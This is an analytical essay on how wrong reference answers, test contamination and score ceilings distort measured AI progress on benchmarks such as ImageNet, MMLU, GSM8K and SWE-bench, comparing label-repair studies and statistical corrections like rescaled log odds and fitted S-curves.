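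OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified, over up to 15 turns per problem. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this, including the line numbers, when given only a task's identifier. These examples prove that the models were exposed to some of the tasks, but they don't show how many points that exposure added, since a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out.

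Measuring the inflation is easier for someone who controls the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) trains predictors of memorisation on a calibration set of test items and uses them to estimate what a model would have scored without contamination. The adjustment worked reliably in simulations on MMLU, and in most settings it worked best when a predictor of memorisation was combined with a predictor of correct answers. The memorisation predictors were nearly perfect on heavily contaminated items but poor on lightly contaminated ones. The study counted only exact copies of test items as contamination, not altered ones.

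A score above the simple ceiling doesn't always mean contamination, either. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, which would put the ceiling near 70% if each broken task failed correct code. The best score is 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and an automated review with human supervision put it at 4.1%. Leaving those tasks out raises the ceiling only to about 75–77%, so models must also be passing some tasks that reviewers consider unfair, either by recalling the original code or by guessing what the hidden tests require. OpenAI had earlier found much less contamination in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified, so guessing may account for more of these passes than recall.

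### Ceilings in tests of people

Psychologists and education researchers studied ceiling bias before it became a problem for AI benchmarks, and they could measure it in simulations where they knew the true scores. In *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008) simulated 200 people taking a test on five occasions, and repeated the simulation 500 times. True scores started at an average of 7.5 and rose in a straight line by a total of 5.0 points. The researchers then lowered every score above a chosen maximum to that maximum and fitted a standard growth model that ignored the cut.

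| Maximum score | People at the maximum on the last occasion | Estimated gain (true gain 5.0) | Runs in which a straight line was correctly preferred to a curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.01 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 17.6% | 4.75 | 34.2% |
| 14 | 28.9% | 4.52 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 42.6% | 4.16 | 0% |

With the lowest maximum, the model underestimates the gain by 17%. When fewer than a fifth of the people have reached the maximum, the estimated gain is only 5% too low, but a researcher would wrongly conclude in about two runs out of three that improvement was slowing. Someone looking for a slowdown in AI is studying the shape of the curve, which a ceiling distorts more easily than the estimated gain.

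The ceiling also created a false correlation between people's starting levels and how much they improved. The two were unrelated in the simulation, but with the maximum score set at 13, the estimated correlation was −0.60, as if those who started behind were catching up. On the last occasion, the ceiling reduced the mean from 12.5 to 11.7 and the variance from 7.2 to 3.0. A simulation in *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* likewise found that a ceiling biases the variance much more than the mean. On an AI benchmark near its ceiling, weaker developers could seem to be catching up with the leaders even if every developer were improving at the same pace.

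Wang and colleagues then analyzed real data from 608 adults aged 19 to 97, who heard a list of 12 words four times and tried to recall it after each hearing. By the fourth trial, 44% of the youngest group remembered all 12 words, against 16% of the oldest. When the analysis ignored the ceiling, the youngest group appeared to improve least, by 3.57 words compared with 3.81 for the oldest. With a censored regression, which treats a full score as "twelve or more", the youngest improved most, by 4.30 words against 3.96 for the oldest. Neither difference is large compared with its standard error, so we can't tell from these data who learns faster. But ignoring the ceiling reduced the youngest group's measured improvement by about 0.7 words and the oldest group's by less than 0.2.

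Ceilings do less damage to some other uses of test scores. *Value Added to What?* (Koedel and Betts, 2010) found that, over a wide range of conditions, they did little damage to value-added estimates, which judge teachers by their students' gains. Such estimates mainly compare teachers with one another, so a loss that affects all of them equally cancels out. The loss doesn't cancel out in a trend over time, because later systems are closer to the ceiling than earlier ones.

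The human studies don't apply exactly to AI benchmarks. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, a score is accurate until it reaches the maximum and can't rise further. Wrong reference answers start to compress an AI system's measured progress long before that, so the share of systems with perfect scores is a poor guide to the size of the bias.

### Reading a flat curve

If the observed error barely changes, and independence holds, the true error has also barely changed in percentage points. But a drop from 1% to 0.5% is only half a percentage point, and it halves the number of mistakes. Whether a flat stretch of the curve hides such a drop depends on how much true error was left.

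In word sense disambiguation, the best published scores stayed between about 79% and 83% for years. Correcting the answer key raises the scores of ConSeC and two similar systems by only three or four points, to between 80% and 85%. That is still well below the maximum, so the plateau was mostly real. But higher scores were possible, even with the same designs. When Philippov and colleagues corrected the training data and retrained the three systems, the systems' scores rose by several points on test sets that the corrections hadn't touched. Language models have since scored well above them.

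The floor explains all of ImageNet's slowdown in 2022 only if the true error kept falling that year at its average rate for the past decade. With an observed error of 9.0%, the formula then requires f to be about 8.9%, which means almost every remaining error would come from a wrong or ambiguous label. If f was lower, the slowdown was partly real and the floor exaggerated it.

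## Wrong reference answers and what repairing them does

Several teams have counted ImageNet's wrong labels. Their totals range from about 6% to about 20%, mostly because the teams disagree about what counts as wrong. The 8.9% that would explain the whole slowdown falls within that range. Some teams also wrote a new answer key and rescored old systems against it, which tests more directly whether systems were improving while their scores stayed flat.

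### Counting ImageNet's wrong labels

ImageNet's makers searched the web for photographs of one class at a time and asked people whether each photograph showed that class. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes the labeling errors this causes. People can accept a school bus as a "passenger car" if "school bus" isn't an option, and a photograph of a desk gets only one label even if it also shows a monitor and a keyboard.

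*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten test sets. The rate ranges from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (sketches), and is 5.8% in ImageNet. Researchers used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels by comparing them with a model's predictions. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged item (or a sample, for the largest sets), and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it.

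The algorithm missed many faulty labels. When experts checked a sample of ImageNet images, they found problems with 41% of the labels it had flagged and 16% of those it hadn't. Unflagged images make up 89% of the test, so these rates imply problems with nearly 20% of all labels. But many of these labels were incomplete rather than wrong, because the image showed the named object along with another from ImageNet's list. Excluding those cases, the experts' figures imply that roughly 9% of all labels don't fit their image at all.

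The most thorough and most recent count is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 images and marked the objects that stand out at first sight. By their count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images have more than one correct label.

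The floor formula, under which either 9% or 12% would be enough to blame the whole slowdown on the answer key, can't apply here. If 12% of the labels are wrong and systems' mistakes are independent of the key's, no system can score above 88%, but the record was 91%. A system that recognised every object but hadn't learned ImageNet's labelling habits would do even worse. On the counts by Volkov and colleagues, it would match the original label on at most 73% of images, because many images have several correct labels and it would have to pick among them at random. The best systems must therefore have learned which label ImageNet tends to use.

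Beyer and colleagues found direct evidence of this. More than three quarters of the images that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. On images labelled "desktop computer", choosing at random among the correct labels would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the best systems then available matched it 71% of the time.

### Rescoring the old systems

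Beyer and colleagues used the predictions of a varied group of models to propose labels for every ImageNet test image. When all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without checking it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each proposed label. The researchers counted every label that survived as correct and dropped the 3,163 images with no surviving label.

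They then rescored systems going back to AlexNet:

| System | Error, original labels | Error, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Noisy Student (2019) | 11.6% | 9.5% |

Every score improved and the ranking changed little, but the measured pace of progress changed considerably. On the original labels, the error halved in about 3.0 years between the first two systems and then at a rate of once every 4.4 years. On the new labels, the halving times are 2.3 and 5.8 years. Correcting the labels made early progress look faster, as the floor formula predicts, but later progress look slower. Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern in percentage points. Each point gained on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

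Their explanation is that later systems improved partly by learning quirks of ImageNet's original labels, and those gains don't count under the new labels. The desktop computer example fits this. But the new labels also put a floor on measured error, because ordinary raters often can't tell similar animal species apart. That floor would also slow the later trend, and the table doesn't separate the two effects.

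The next table uses Volkov and colleagues' results for three systems on the 2026 labels and leaves out the images that show no ImageNet object. EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 are image classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, and GPT-5.4 is a general language model that accepts images.

| System | Error, original labels | Error, new labels | Error on images whose original label was right | Error on images whose original label was wrong |
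|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 55.9% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 12.9% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 66.0% |
| EVA-02 | 8.7% | 8.6% | 3.2% | 66.4% |

The last two columns use the new labels. EVA-02 is far better than GPT-5.4 on images whose original label was correct, and clearly worse on the mislabelled ones. Its totals imply that it gave the original wrong label on at least a third of the mislabelled images, which is hard to do without learning from similar mistakes in training. Correcting the labels therefore raises GPT-5.4's score by five points but hardly changes EVA-02's.

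The measured progress from EfficientNetV2 to EVA-02 depends on how one treats the mislabelled images. The error falls 1.5-fold on the original labels and 1.4-fold if one corrects the wrong ones. If one drops the mislabelled images instead, it falls 2.1-fold, because all of the improvement was on correctly labelled images. Neither repair is obviously right. Dropping the images leaves an easier test, since annotators probably mislabel difficult pictures more often. Correcting the labels penalises EVA-02 for errors it learned from its training labels and might easily lose with better ones.

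Correcting the reference answers also changes some ranks, though not the top two. Among the ten systems that Volkov and colleagues tested, EfficientNetV2 drops from third to fifth as two models trained on images with text overtake it.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a more dramatic reversal among 34 ImageNet models, but only on the mislabelled images. When these were scored against the corrected labels, the leading model fell to 29th place and ResNet-18, the least accurate, rose to first. Removing the bad labels from the full test set left the ranking largely unchanged. The reversal deserves some caution, because some of it is arithmetic: a model that matches a wrong label can't also match the right one. The model used to find the errors probably matters too. ResNet-50's predictions determined which labels were flagged as suspicious and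 what the corrected labels would be, provided that most workers agreed. It's therefore not surprising that ResNet-50 came second and its smaller relative, ResNet-18, first.

### A fresh test set instead of a new key

Researchers can also check a benchmark by rebuilding it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs from the same source as ImageNet's, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested models from a decade of research. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a test with smaller images and ten classes. If years of tuning on the old images had produced improvements that applied only to those images, the newest models' accuracy should have dropped the most on the new ones.

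Accuracy on ImageNet was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test than on the old one, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10.

The size of the drop is weak evidence about the systems. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how readily annotators had matched the chosen images to their class. Average accuracy was 12 points below the original test on one version and 2 points above it on another. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in how the replication matched the difficulty of the original. After they corrected for it, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

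Whether the new test shows faster or slower progress depends on the scale, but none of the differences suggests that the progress was an illusion. From AlexNet to the most accurate model, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points on the old images and 28 on the new ones. The log odds of a correct answer rose by 1.3 on the old images and 1.2 on the new ones, and the error rate fell 2.5-fold on the old and 2.0-fold on the new.

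This can be reconciled with Beyer and colleagues' finding that later gains carried over poorly, because a new test built by the old procedure repeats the old labelling habits, and a system that has learned them benefits on both tests. Volkov and colleagues estimate that the new test has even more wrong labels than the original. Among images on which two very different models agree, 11% of labels were wrong in the new set and 5% in the old. Recht and colleagues also tested models only up to 83% accuracy, while in Beyer and colleagues' data the link between old and new scores is weakest among more accurate models. A fresh test set can therefore provide good evidence that models have not memorised the images, but only weak evidence about whether the labels are correct.

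### Exam questions and arithmetic

Language benchmarks have similar faults. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They looked for unclear questions, unclear options, questions with no correct option or more than one, and wrong answers in the key. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty. The faults are heavily concentrated in some subjects, and in virology 57% of the sampled questions had one. Many of these were simple questions with the wrong answer marked, probably because of errors in copying from a textbook.

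If every faulty question counted against a system, the resulting 6.5% error floor would halve the apparent speed of progress once the observed error reached 13%. The real effect is probably smaller, because systems often give the expected answer to a faulty question. In law and formal logic, some models did as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect memorisation. The law results may have another explanation, since many questions don't say they are about the United States and a model can simply assume it.

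The large changes in ranking that the study reports are less impressive than they look. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first when the researchers removed the faulty questions, but the 16th place was on a long public leaderboard and the first place was among only ten models. Only 43 sound virology questions were left in the sample, and all ten models got between 37 and 40 of them right. In another subject, GPT-4's score fell from 0.91 to 0.43. Removing bad questions can't cause a drop that large unless most of the questions were bad, so the two evaluations probably used different prompts or different methods of extracting the answers. Gema and colleagues show convincingly that the answer key is poor in some subjects, but not that repairing it changes which model leads overall, and they did not measure the pace of progress.

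Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks that many people regarded as solved. They gave each question to several strong models and examined by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 310 of the 3,062 questions from the fourteen text benchmarks and corrected the answers to 26. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a score of 100% should be possible.

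For most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent mistakes were caused by flaws in the benchmark. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model got everything right. When models score about 95% on a test, as they had on the primary-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the missing 5% therefore can't be assumed to come only from bad questions. One question that models still failed describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink." Most models, including o3-mini, gave the wrong answer about whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Cleaning lowered the measured error and showed that some of it was real, so the old tests had not quite reached their ceilings.

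### A repair that didn't last

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to repair the original SWE-bench, which included some problems that were impossible to solve as stated. The repaired version is a checked selection of 500 programming problems, and Epoch AI later estimated that 5–10% of them are faulty.

OpenAI's audit was the more thorough of the two. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked the problems they flagged. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the code.

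On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced the audit's results and recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, rather than repairing SWE-bench Verified a second time. It also cited contamination as a reason, which correcting the tests could not have fixed. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". SWE-Bench Pro now appears to have a larger share of broken tasks, about 30% by OpenAI's estimate, compared with the roughly 16% of problems that the audit faulted in SWE-bench Verified.

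Withdrawing a benchmark also makes progress harder to measure. Its trend line stops, and the new benchmark's line starts with whatever systems are current, so someone has to run older systems on the new benchmark to compare them with current ones.

### How to repair an answer key

A repair starts with a search for suspect items, usually those on which capable systems disagree with the key or with each other. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws on psychometrics, where test designers compare the pattern of answers to one item with the pattern on the rest of the test. For example, a question that weak systems answer correctly more often than strong ones may well have a wrong key. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the items that raised no suspicion. Checking such a sample raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%.

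Next, several people judge each suspect item without knowing which answer came from a system. They should choose among alternatives instead of confirming a proposed answer, as annotators did for *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), where they picked all the labels that fit an image from a list of candidates. In a case study described by Volkov and colleagues, trained annotators looked again at difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with them, and accepted the model's answer about half the time. Disagreement with a model is therefore a good reason to recheck an item, but the other half of the model's answers were wrong, and reviewers who see a model's suggestion may lean toward it.

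The reviewers then correct the faulty items or drop them. They can fix a wrong answer, but they usually have to drop a contradictory or incomplete question. Since the choice between correcting and dropping can change the measured rate of progress, as it did between EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02, it's best to publish results for both methods.

Finally, old systems need rescoring as well as new ones. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) show how much this matters in *When does dough become a bagel?* On an existing version of ImageNet with several accepted labels per image, a large model called ViT-3B made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them all and decided that 298, or 44%, weren't clear mistakes, which raised ViT-3B's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. A newer model, Greedy Soups, scored 98.6% after the panel had reviewed its mistakes too.

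With both models rescored, the error falls from 2.1% for ViT-3B to 1.4% for Greedy Soups, or 1.5-fold. Comparing ViT-3B's old score with Greedy Soups' new one would make the error seem to fall from 3.7% to 1.4%, or 2.6-fold, and most of that drop would come from the panel's work. Rescoring is easy if developers save every answer their systems give, as Vasudevan and colleagues recommend, but it can be impossible if a system has been withdrawn and only its total score remains.

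### Checking only the failures

Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only images that the models had got wrong according to the key. This saves a lot of work, but it biases the repaired score upwards, because the review can reclassify apparent mistakes as correct but misses cases where a model's wrong answer matches an error in the key.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and 30 of them have a wrong answer key. System A answers 24 of the 30 correctly and gives the key's wrong answer on the other six. It also gets 20 of the remaining 970 items wrong. Its true error is 26 items, or 2.6%, but the test marks 44 answers wrong. Reviewers check those 44 and correct the 24 wrong keys. System A's measured error is now 20 items, or 2.0%, which is below its true error because the reviewers didn't check the six items where its wrong answer matched the key.

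System B is as good as A, but its six matches with wrong keys are mostly on different items. If nobody reviews B's failures, it still loses credit for about five correct answers where the key remains wrong. It also loses credit, fairly, for about five wrong answers on the corrected items. Its measured error is therefore about 3.0%, half again as high as A's, even though the systems are equally good, because the reviewers checked only A's mistakes.

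Greedy Soups shows the same effect in practice. It scored 98.1% when the panel had reviewed only ViT-3B's mistakes, and 98.6% after the panel had also reviewed those of Greedy Soups. If panels review the failures of each new record-holder but not those of older systems, the bias accumulates and the measured trend becomes too steep.

The corrections also affect comparisons between models and people. They raised ViT-3B's score by 1.6 points but the best human labeller's by only 0.1. Some of this difference is fair, because an earlier panel had already reviewed the human's answers but had never seen many of the model's. However, the new panel also overturned some of the earlier panel's decisions, only on images where a change could raise a model's score.

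Beyer and colleagues took a similar shortcut when they kept the original label wherever all their models agreed with it. They considered this safe, but classifiers trained on the same labels don't make mistakes independently. EVA-02 repeats the original mistake on at least a third of the mislabelled images. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that their own review can miss errors in the same way. The remedy is again to check a random sample, this time of items that the systems passed. If a system matched a wrong key on 2% of the sampled items, one can subtract 2% of its passes from its score without checking the rest.

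### Too few hard items

Correcting wrong reference answers can make an old benchmark useful again for a while, if the errors are scattered and systems haven't learned them. In the word-sense data of Philippov and colleagues, measured progress was nearly four-fold with the corrected answer key, compared with 1.6-fold with the original. On ImageNet, classifiers had learned quirks of the original labels, and correcting the labels didn't speed up the recent trend. Repair therefore doesn't reliably restore a trend, but it does help show how much of a slowdown came from the answer key.

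Even with a perfect answer key, few items are still hard enough to separate the best systems. Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned GSM8K sample has 274 questions. If one model gets six of them wrong and the next gets three wrong, the error rate has halved, but the difference is only about one standard error. A test needs about 100 items to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 10%, and about 1,100 to distinguish 2% from 1%. Correcting the answers to easy questions doesn't make them harder, and removing faulty items makes the shortage slightly worse.

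Vasudevan and colleagues tried to get around this by collecting the hard items that were left. They selected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made a mistake that would be obvious to a person. This small test leaves plenty of room for improvement, as the best of the later models they tried got 42 right. It is biased against the four models used to choose the images, one of which scores zero by design. It is also useless for measuring past progress, because most models from AlexNet to the ResNets got between 10 and 25 of the images right, with little sign of improvement, while the error on the full test fell by half.

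## Correcting a trend while keeping the old test set

Repairing an answer key takes a lot of expert work, but the old scores are already available, so researchers have tried to correct the trend with statistics alone. They stretch the scale near the top, fit a curve with its own upper limit, or treat a full score as a lower bound on ability. These methods all depend on where the ceiling is, and the scores contain little information about that. A newer approach is to use the saved answers to compare how systems solved the items they got right.

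### Rescaling to the ceiling

Let s be the score, g the guessing level and c the score ceiling. The share of the usable range that a system has covered is (s − g)/(c − g), and the log odds of this share simplify to

adjusted log odds = ln((s − g) / (c − s))

Near the top, s − g hardly changes from one system to the next, so the result depends almost entirely on c − s, the distance left to the ceiling. With no guessing and a ceiling of 100%, the formula gives ordinary log odds.

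If systems' mistakes are independent of the answer key's, and guessing plays no part, this correction is exact. The ceiling is then 1 − f, where f is the error floor, and 1 − s/c equals the system's true error. The difficulty is that c has to be very accurate. The table shows a system that improves from 90% to 94%, with g = 0:

| Ceiling | Adjusted log odds at 90% | Adjusted log odds at 94% | Gain |
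|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.20 | 2.75 | 0.55 |
| 97% | 2.55 | 3.44 | 0.89 |
| 95% | 2.89 | 4.54 | 1.65 |

Lowering the ceiling by five points triples the measured gain. On a test with 500 questions, a score of 94% means 30 failures. If the ceiling is 95%, 25 of them are due to errors in the answer key and five are the system's own mistakes, so the estimate depends on those five questions. One more correct answer then adds about 0.23 to the log odds, compared with 0.04 if the ceiling is 100%.

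Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, cite evidence that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by one to three points, and that changing the testing software can shift a score by more than five. If the system in the table had scored 92% instead of 94%, its log odds would be 0.31 lower with a ceiling of 100% and 1.12 lower with a ceiling of 95%.

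Overestimating the error floor can make steady progress look like an acceleration, while underestimating it leaves part of the false slowdown in place. In the earlier worked series, the true error halved every period and the floor was 3%, but the uncorrected errors took 2.5 periods to halve at the end. Subtracting a floor of 2% reduces that final halving time to 1.5 periods. Subtracting 4% gives halving times of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 periods. Since any single estimate of the floor could be too high or too low, a cautious analyst should publish the trend for a range of floors.

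Four versions of SWE-bench show both the use and the limits of rescaling. The scores, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor Claude Mythos Preview, come from *SWE-bench*, an online reference page:

| Version | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in points | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 1.30 |
| Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 1.12 |
| Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 9.5 | 0.67 |
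| Multimodal | 27.1% | 59.0% | 31.9 | 1.35 |

The gain on the multimodal version is more than twice the gain on Verified in percentage points, but almost the same in log odds. We would expect this if much of the percentage-point difference came from the older model already being closer to the maximum score on Verified.

Adjusting for the ceiling removes this agreement. If Verified's ceiling is 95%, the top of Epoch AI's range, its gain doubles to 2.71. At 90%, the bottom of that range, or at the 84% that OpenAI's audit allows, the formula is undefined because the score of 93.9% is above the ceiling. The correction fails when a system gets credit on faulty items.

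Some researchers use human work to set the top of the scale. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software maintainers decided whether to accept AI-written fixes. They accepted only 68% of the original human-written fixes, so METR divides every model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose fixes they accept 34% of the time gets a normalized score of 50%. The division also makes every gain in percentage points about 1.5 times as large. This sensibly allows for strict or inconsistent reviewers, but 68% is a human baseline and not a ceiling, since maintainers might accept better code more often. METR regards its evidence on the rate of improvement as only suggestive.

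The guessing level is easier to handle, because the test's format usually determines it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI's combined index rescales benchmark scores so that random guessing counts as zero. This matters little near the top of the scale, where, with four options per question, it lowers the log odds of a 94% score from 2.75 to 2.44. It matters much more near the bottom, because an unlucky system can score below the guessing level, where the logarithm is again undefined.

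### Clipping extreme scores

A perfect score has infinite log odds, so one such score would make any average or fitted line unusable. The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces scores very close to 0% or 100% with slightly less extreme ones. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measure how quickly AI models lose their share of revenue when rivals release better ones. To build their measure of capability, they clip accuracies at 0.5% and 99.5% before converting them to log odds, which keeps the log odds between about −5.3 and 5.3.

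*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, moves only scores of exactly 0% or 100%, shifting them inward by 0.1 percentage points. A perfect score then has log odds of 6.9, compared with 5.3 under the clipping rule of Zhang and colleagues. The difference of 1.6 is larger than a year's progress on GPQA-Diamond, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.0 for record-setting models. A system that goes from 98% to 100% gains 1.4 under the clipping rule and 3.0 under this one. Moving only scores of 0% and 100% can also reverse a ranking. On a test with 10,000 questions, a system with one mistake has log odds of 9.2, while a system with none has 6.9.

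These choices don't matter for a trend that ends at 94%. But if the last few points are at or near 100%, the clipping rule can determine the slope, and an analyst should check whether the result holds under a different rule. A standard alternative is to add 0.5 to the counts of both right and wrong answers. A perfect score then becomes log-odds of 4.1 on a 30-question test and 6.9 on a 500-question test, because a perfect score on the longer test is much stronger evidence of high accuracy.

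Clipping also doesn't correct for wrong reference answers. If they cap scores at 95%, a clipping limit of 99.5% has no effect and the log odds still flatten.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether using log odds helps predict missing benchmark scores. They collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and tried to recover them from the others. They compared seven ways of transforming scores, each with 12 prediction methods. The best method that could fill in every gap used log odds, and half of its predictions were within 4.6 percentage points of the hidden score.

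But *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports that log odds often made predictions worse. With log odds, two of its main methods did worse on three of four score collections, including the one from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, and about equally well on the fourth. In one case, the share of variation that the predictions explained fell from 61% to 49%. Log odds helped some of the other methods on two collections. Cutting off predictions at 0% and 100% also helped, raising the explained share by 7 percentage points for one method and 19 for another on the data from Zeng and Papailiopoulos. These results undermine the idea that log odds are automatically the better scale for real scores, although they come from tests of prediction, not of rates of progress.

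### Letting the curve find its own limit

If nobody has measured the ceiling, an analyst can try to estimate it from the trend. An S-curve in time with a free limit has the form

score = g + (c − g) / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where t is the date, k sets the speed and m is the date on which the curve is halfway between the guessing level and the ceiling. The fitting procedure chooses c along with k and m.

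The early scores can't determine the ceiling c. Long before the midpoint m, the curve is almost exactly g + (c − g)e^(−km) × e^(kt), which is exponential growth above g. The data then determine the speed k and the product (c − g)e^(−km), but not c and m separately, because a lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint can give the same product. The table shows two such curves with no guessing. The second has a ceiling of 60%, is 12% faster than the first and reaches its midpoint about ten months earlier.

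| Year | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| 6 | 73.1% | 53.1% |
| 7 | 88.1% | 57.6% |

For the first four years the curves differ by at most 0.6 points, less than half the standard error of a 12% score on a 500-question test. Three years later they are 30 points apart. At the end of year 4, a fitting program would still return a best value for c, but that value would mostly reflect noise.

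Analysts often use a power law when they plot error against computing power or training data instead of time:

error = a·x^(−b) + f

Here x is the amount of computing power or data, a and b describe how quickly the error falls, and the constant f is the error floor. If x grows by the same factor between three measurements e₁, e₂ and e₃, one can solve for the floor directly:

f = (e₁e₃ − e₂²) / (e₁ + e₃ − 2e₂)

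The formula recovers the true floor of 3% from the first three observed errors in the earlier series (26.3%, 14.6% and 8.8%). If the middle error is one point lower, the formula gives 5.8%, and if it is one point higher, the formula gives −3.4%, which is impossible. On a 500-question test, the standard error of that middle measurement is about 1.6 points, which is larger than either change. More measurements reduce the noise, but they help only if progress follows the assumed curve.

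This went wrong in one forum analysis. The analyst fitted S-curves with free upper limits to score trends on four leaderboards, apparently including SWE-bench Verified, hoping to find the share of unsolvable tasks. Every curve levelled off below 80%. The analyst thought it implausible that more than a fifth of the tasks were faulty, and so concluded that progress was slowing.

Neither reading fits the SWE-bench Verified results well. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, at least 14 points above where the fitted curves levelled off, and it also scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Contamination may explain some of the Verified score, but an analyst who took the fitted limit literally would have ruled out the next improvement.

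The way a test is run can also limit scores. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models work on SWE-bench Verified and changed how much text they may produce. When it re-ran the test for key models, their performance improved significantly. Anyone who had fitted a curve to the older results would have mistaken the old set-up's restrictions for part of the benchmark's ceiling or for a limit on the models.

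*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) applies S-curves to a measure with no maximum score. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR has fitted an exponential curve to it. The paper fits S-curves instead and dates the steepest point for basic model capabilities to just after 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It predicts that reasoning capabilities will reach their steepest point soon and then plateau.

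In a simple S-curve that starts at zero, the steepest point lies at half the limit, so anyone who dates that point is also estimating the limit. The paper compares the models by how well they fit past data, but the table above shows that two curves can fit the past equally well and then diverge completely. The paper acknowledges that its model assumes a plateau unless there are major breakthroughs. The S-curve shows that the past data allow a plateau, which counters the claim that those data prove continued exponential growth, but it is only weak evidence that a plateau is coming.

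The forum analyst also made a more promising suggestion, to compare the two halves of the curve. If improvement is steady and task difficulty is spread symmetrically, scores should slow down near the top in a mirror image of how they sped up at the bottom. One could fit the lower half of each benchmark's curve and check whether the upper half rises more slowly than the fit predicts. The analyst recognised that a single benchmark would give a weak signal, so the comparison would need many. It would also need a known ceiling for each benchmark, because faulty items stretch the upper half just as a real slowdown would.

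### Models that fix the limit in advance

Researchers can avoid estimating a limit by assuming one. Erdil and Besiroglu's model of ImageNet, which produced the estimate that the computing power needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, is a good example. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, accuracy behaves like a product of two S-curves:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps each factor between 0 and 1. C and D both grow with the year. C also grows with the computing power used in training, and D with the number of training images. When C and D are both large, the error is approximately the sum of two power laws, one in computing power and one in data, with no constant added. Accuracy in the model can therefore approach 100%, and the model has no term for wrong labels.

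It does contain a limit set by the training data rather than by the test. For a fixed number of training images, σ(D) is the highest accuracy that any amount of computing power can reach. With the paper's central estimates and the 1.28 million images used to train AlexNet, that limit is about 86% for 2012 methods and 88% for 2022 methods. The 2022 record for systems without extra training data was 88.5%, close to the estimate. With a hundred times as many images, the 2022 limit rises to about 91%, though the uncertainty in these estimates is large.

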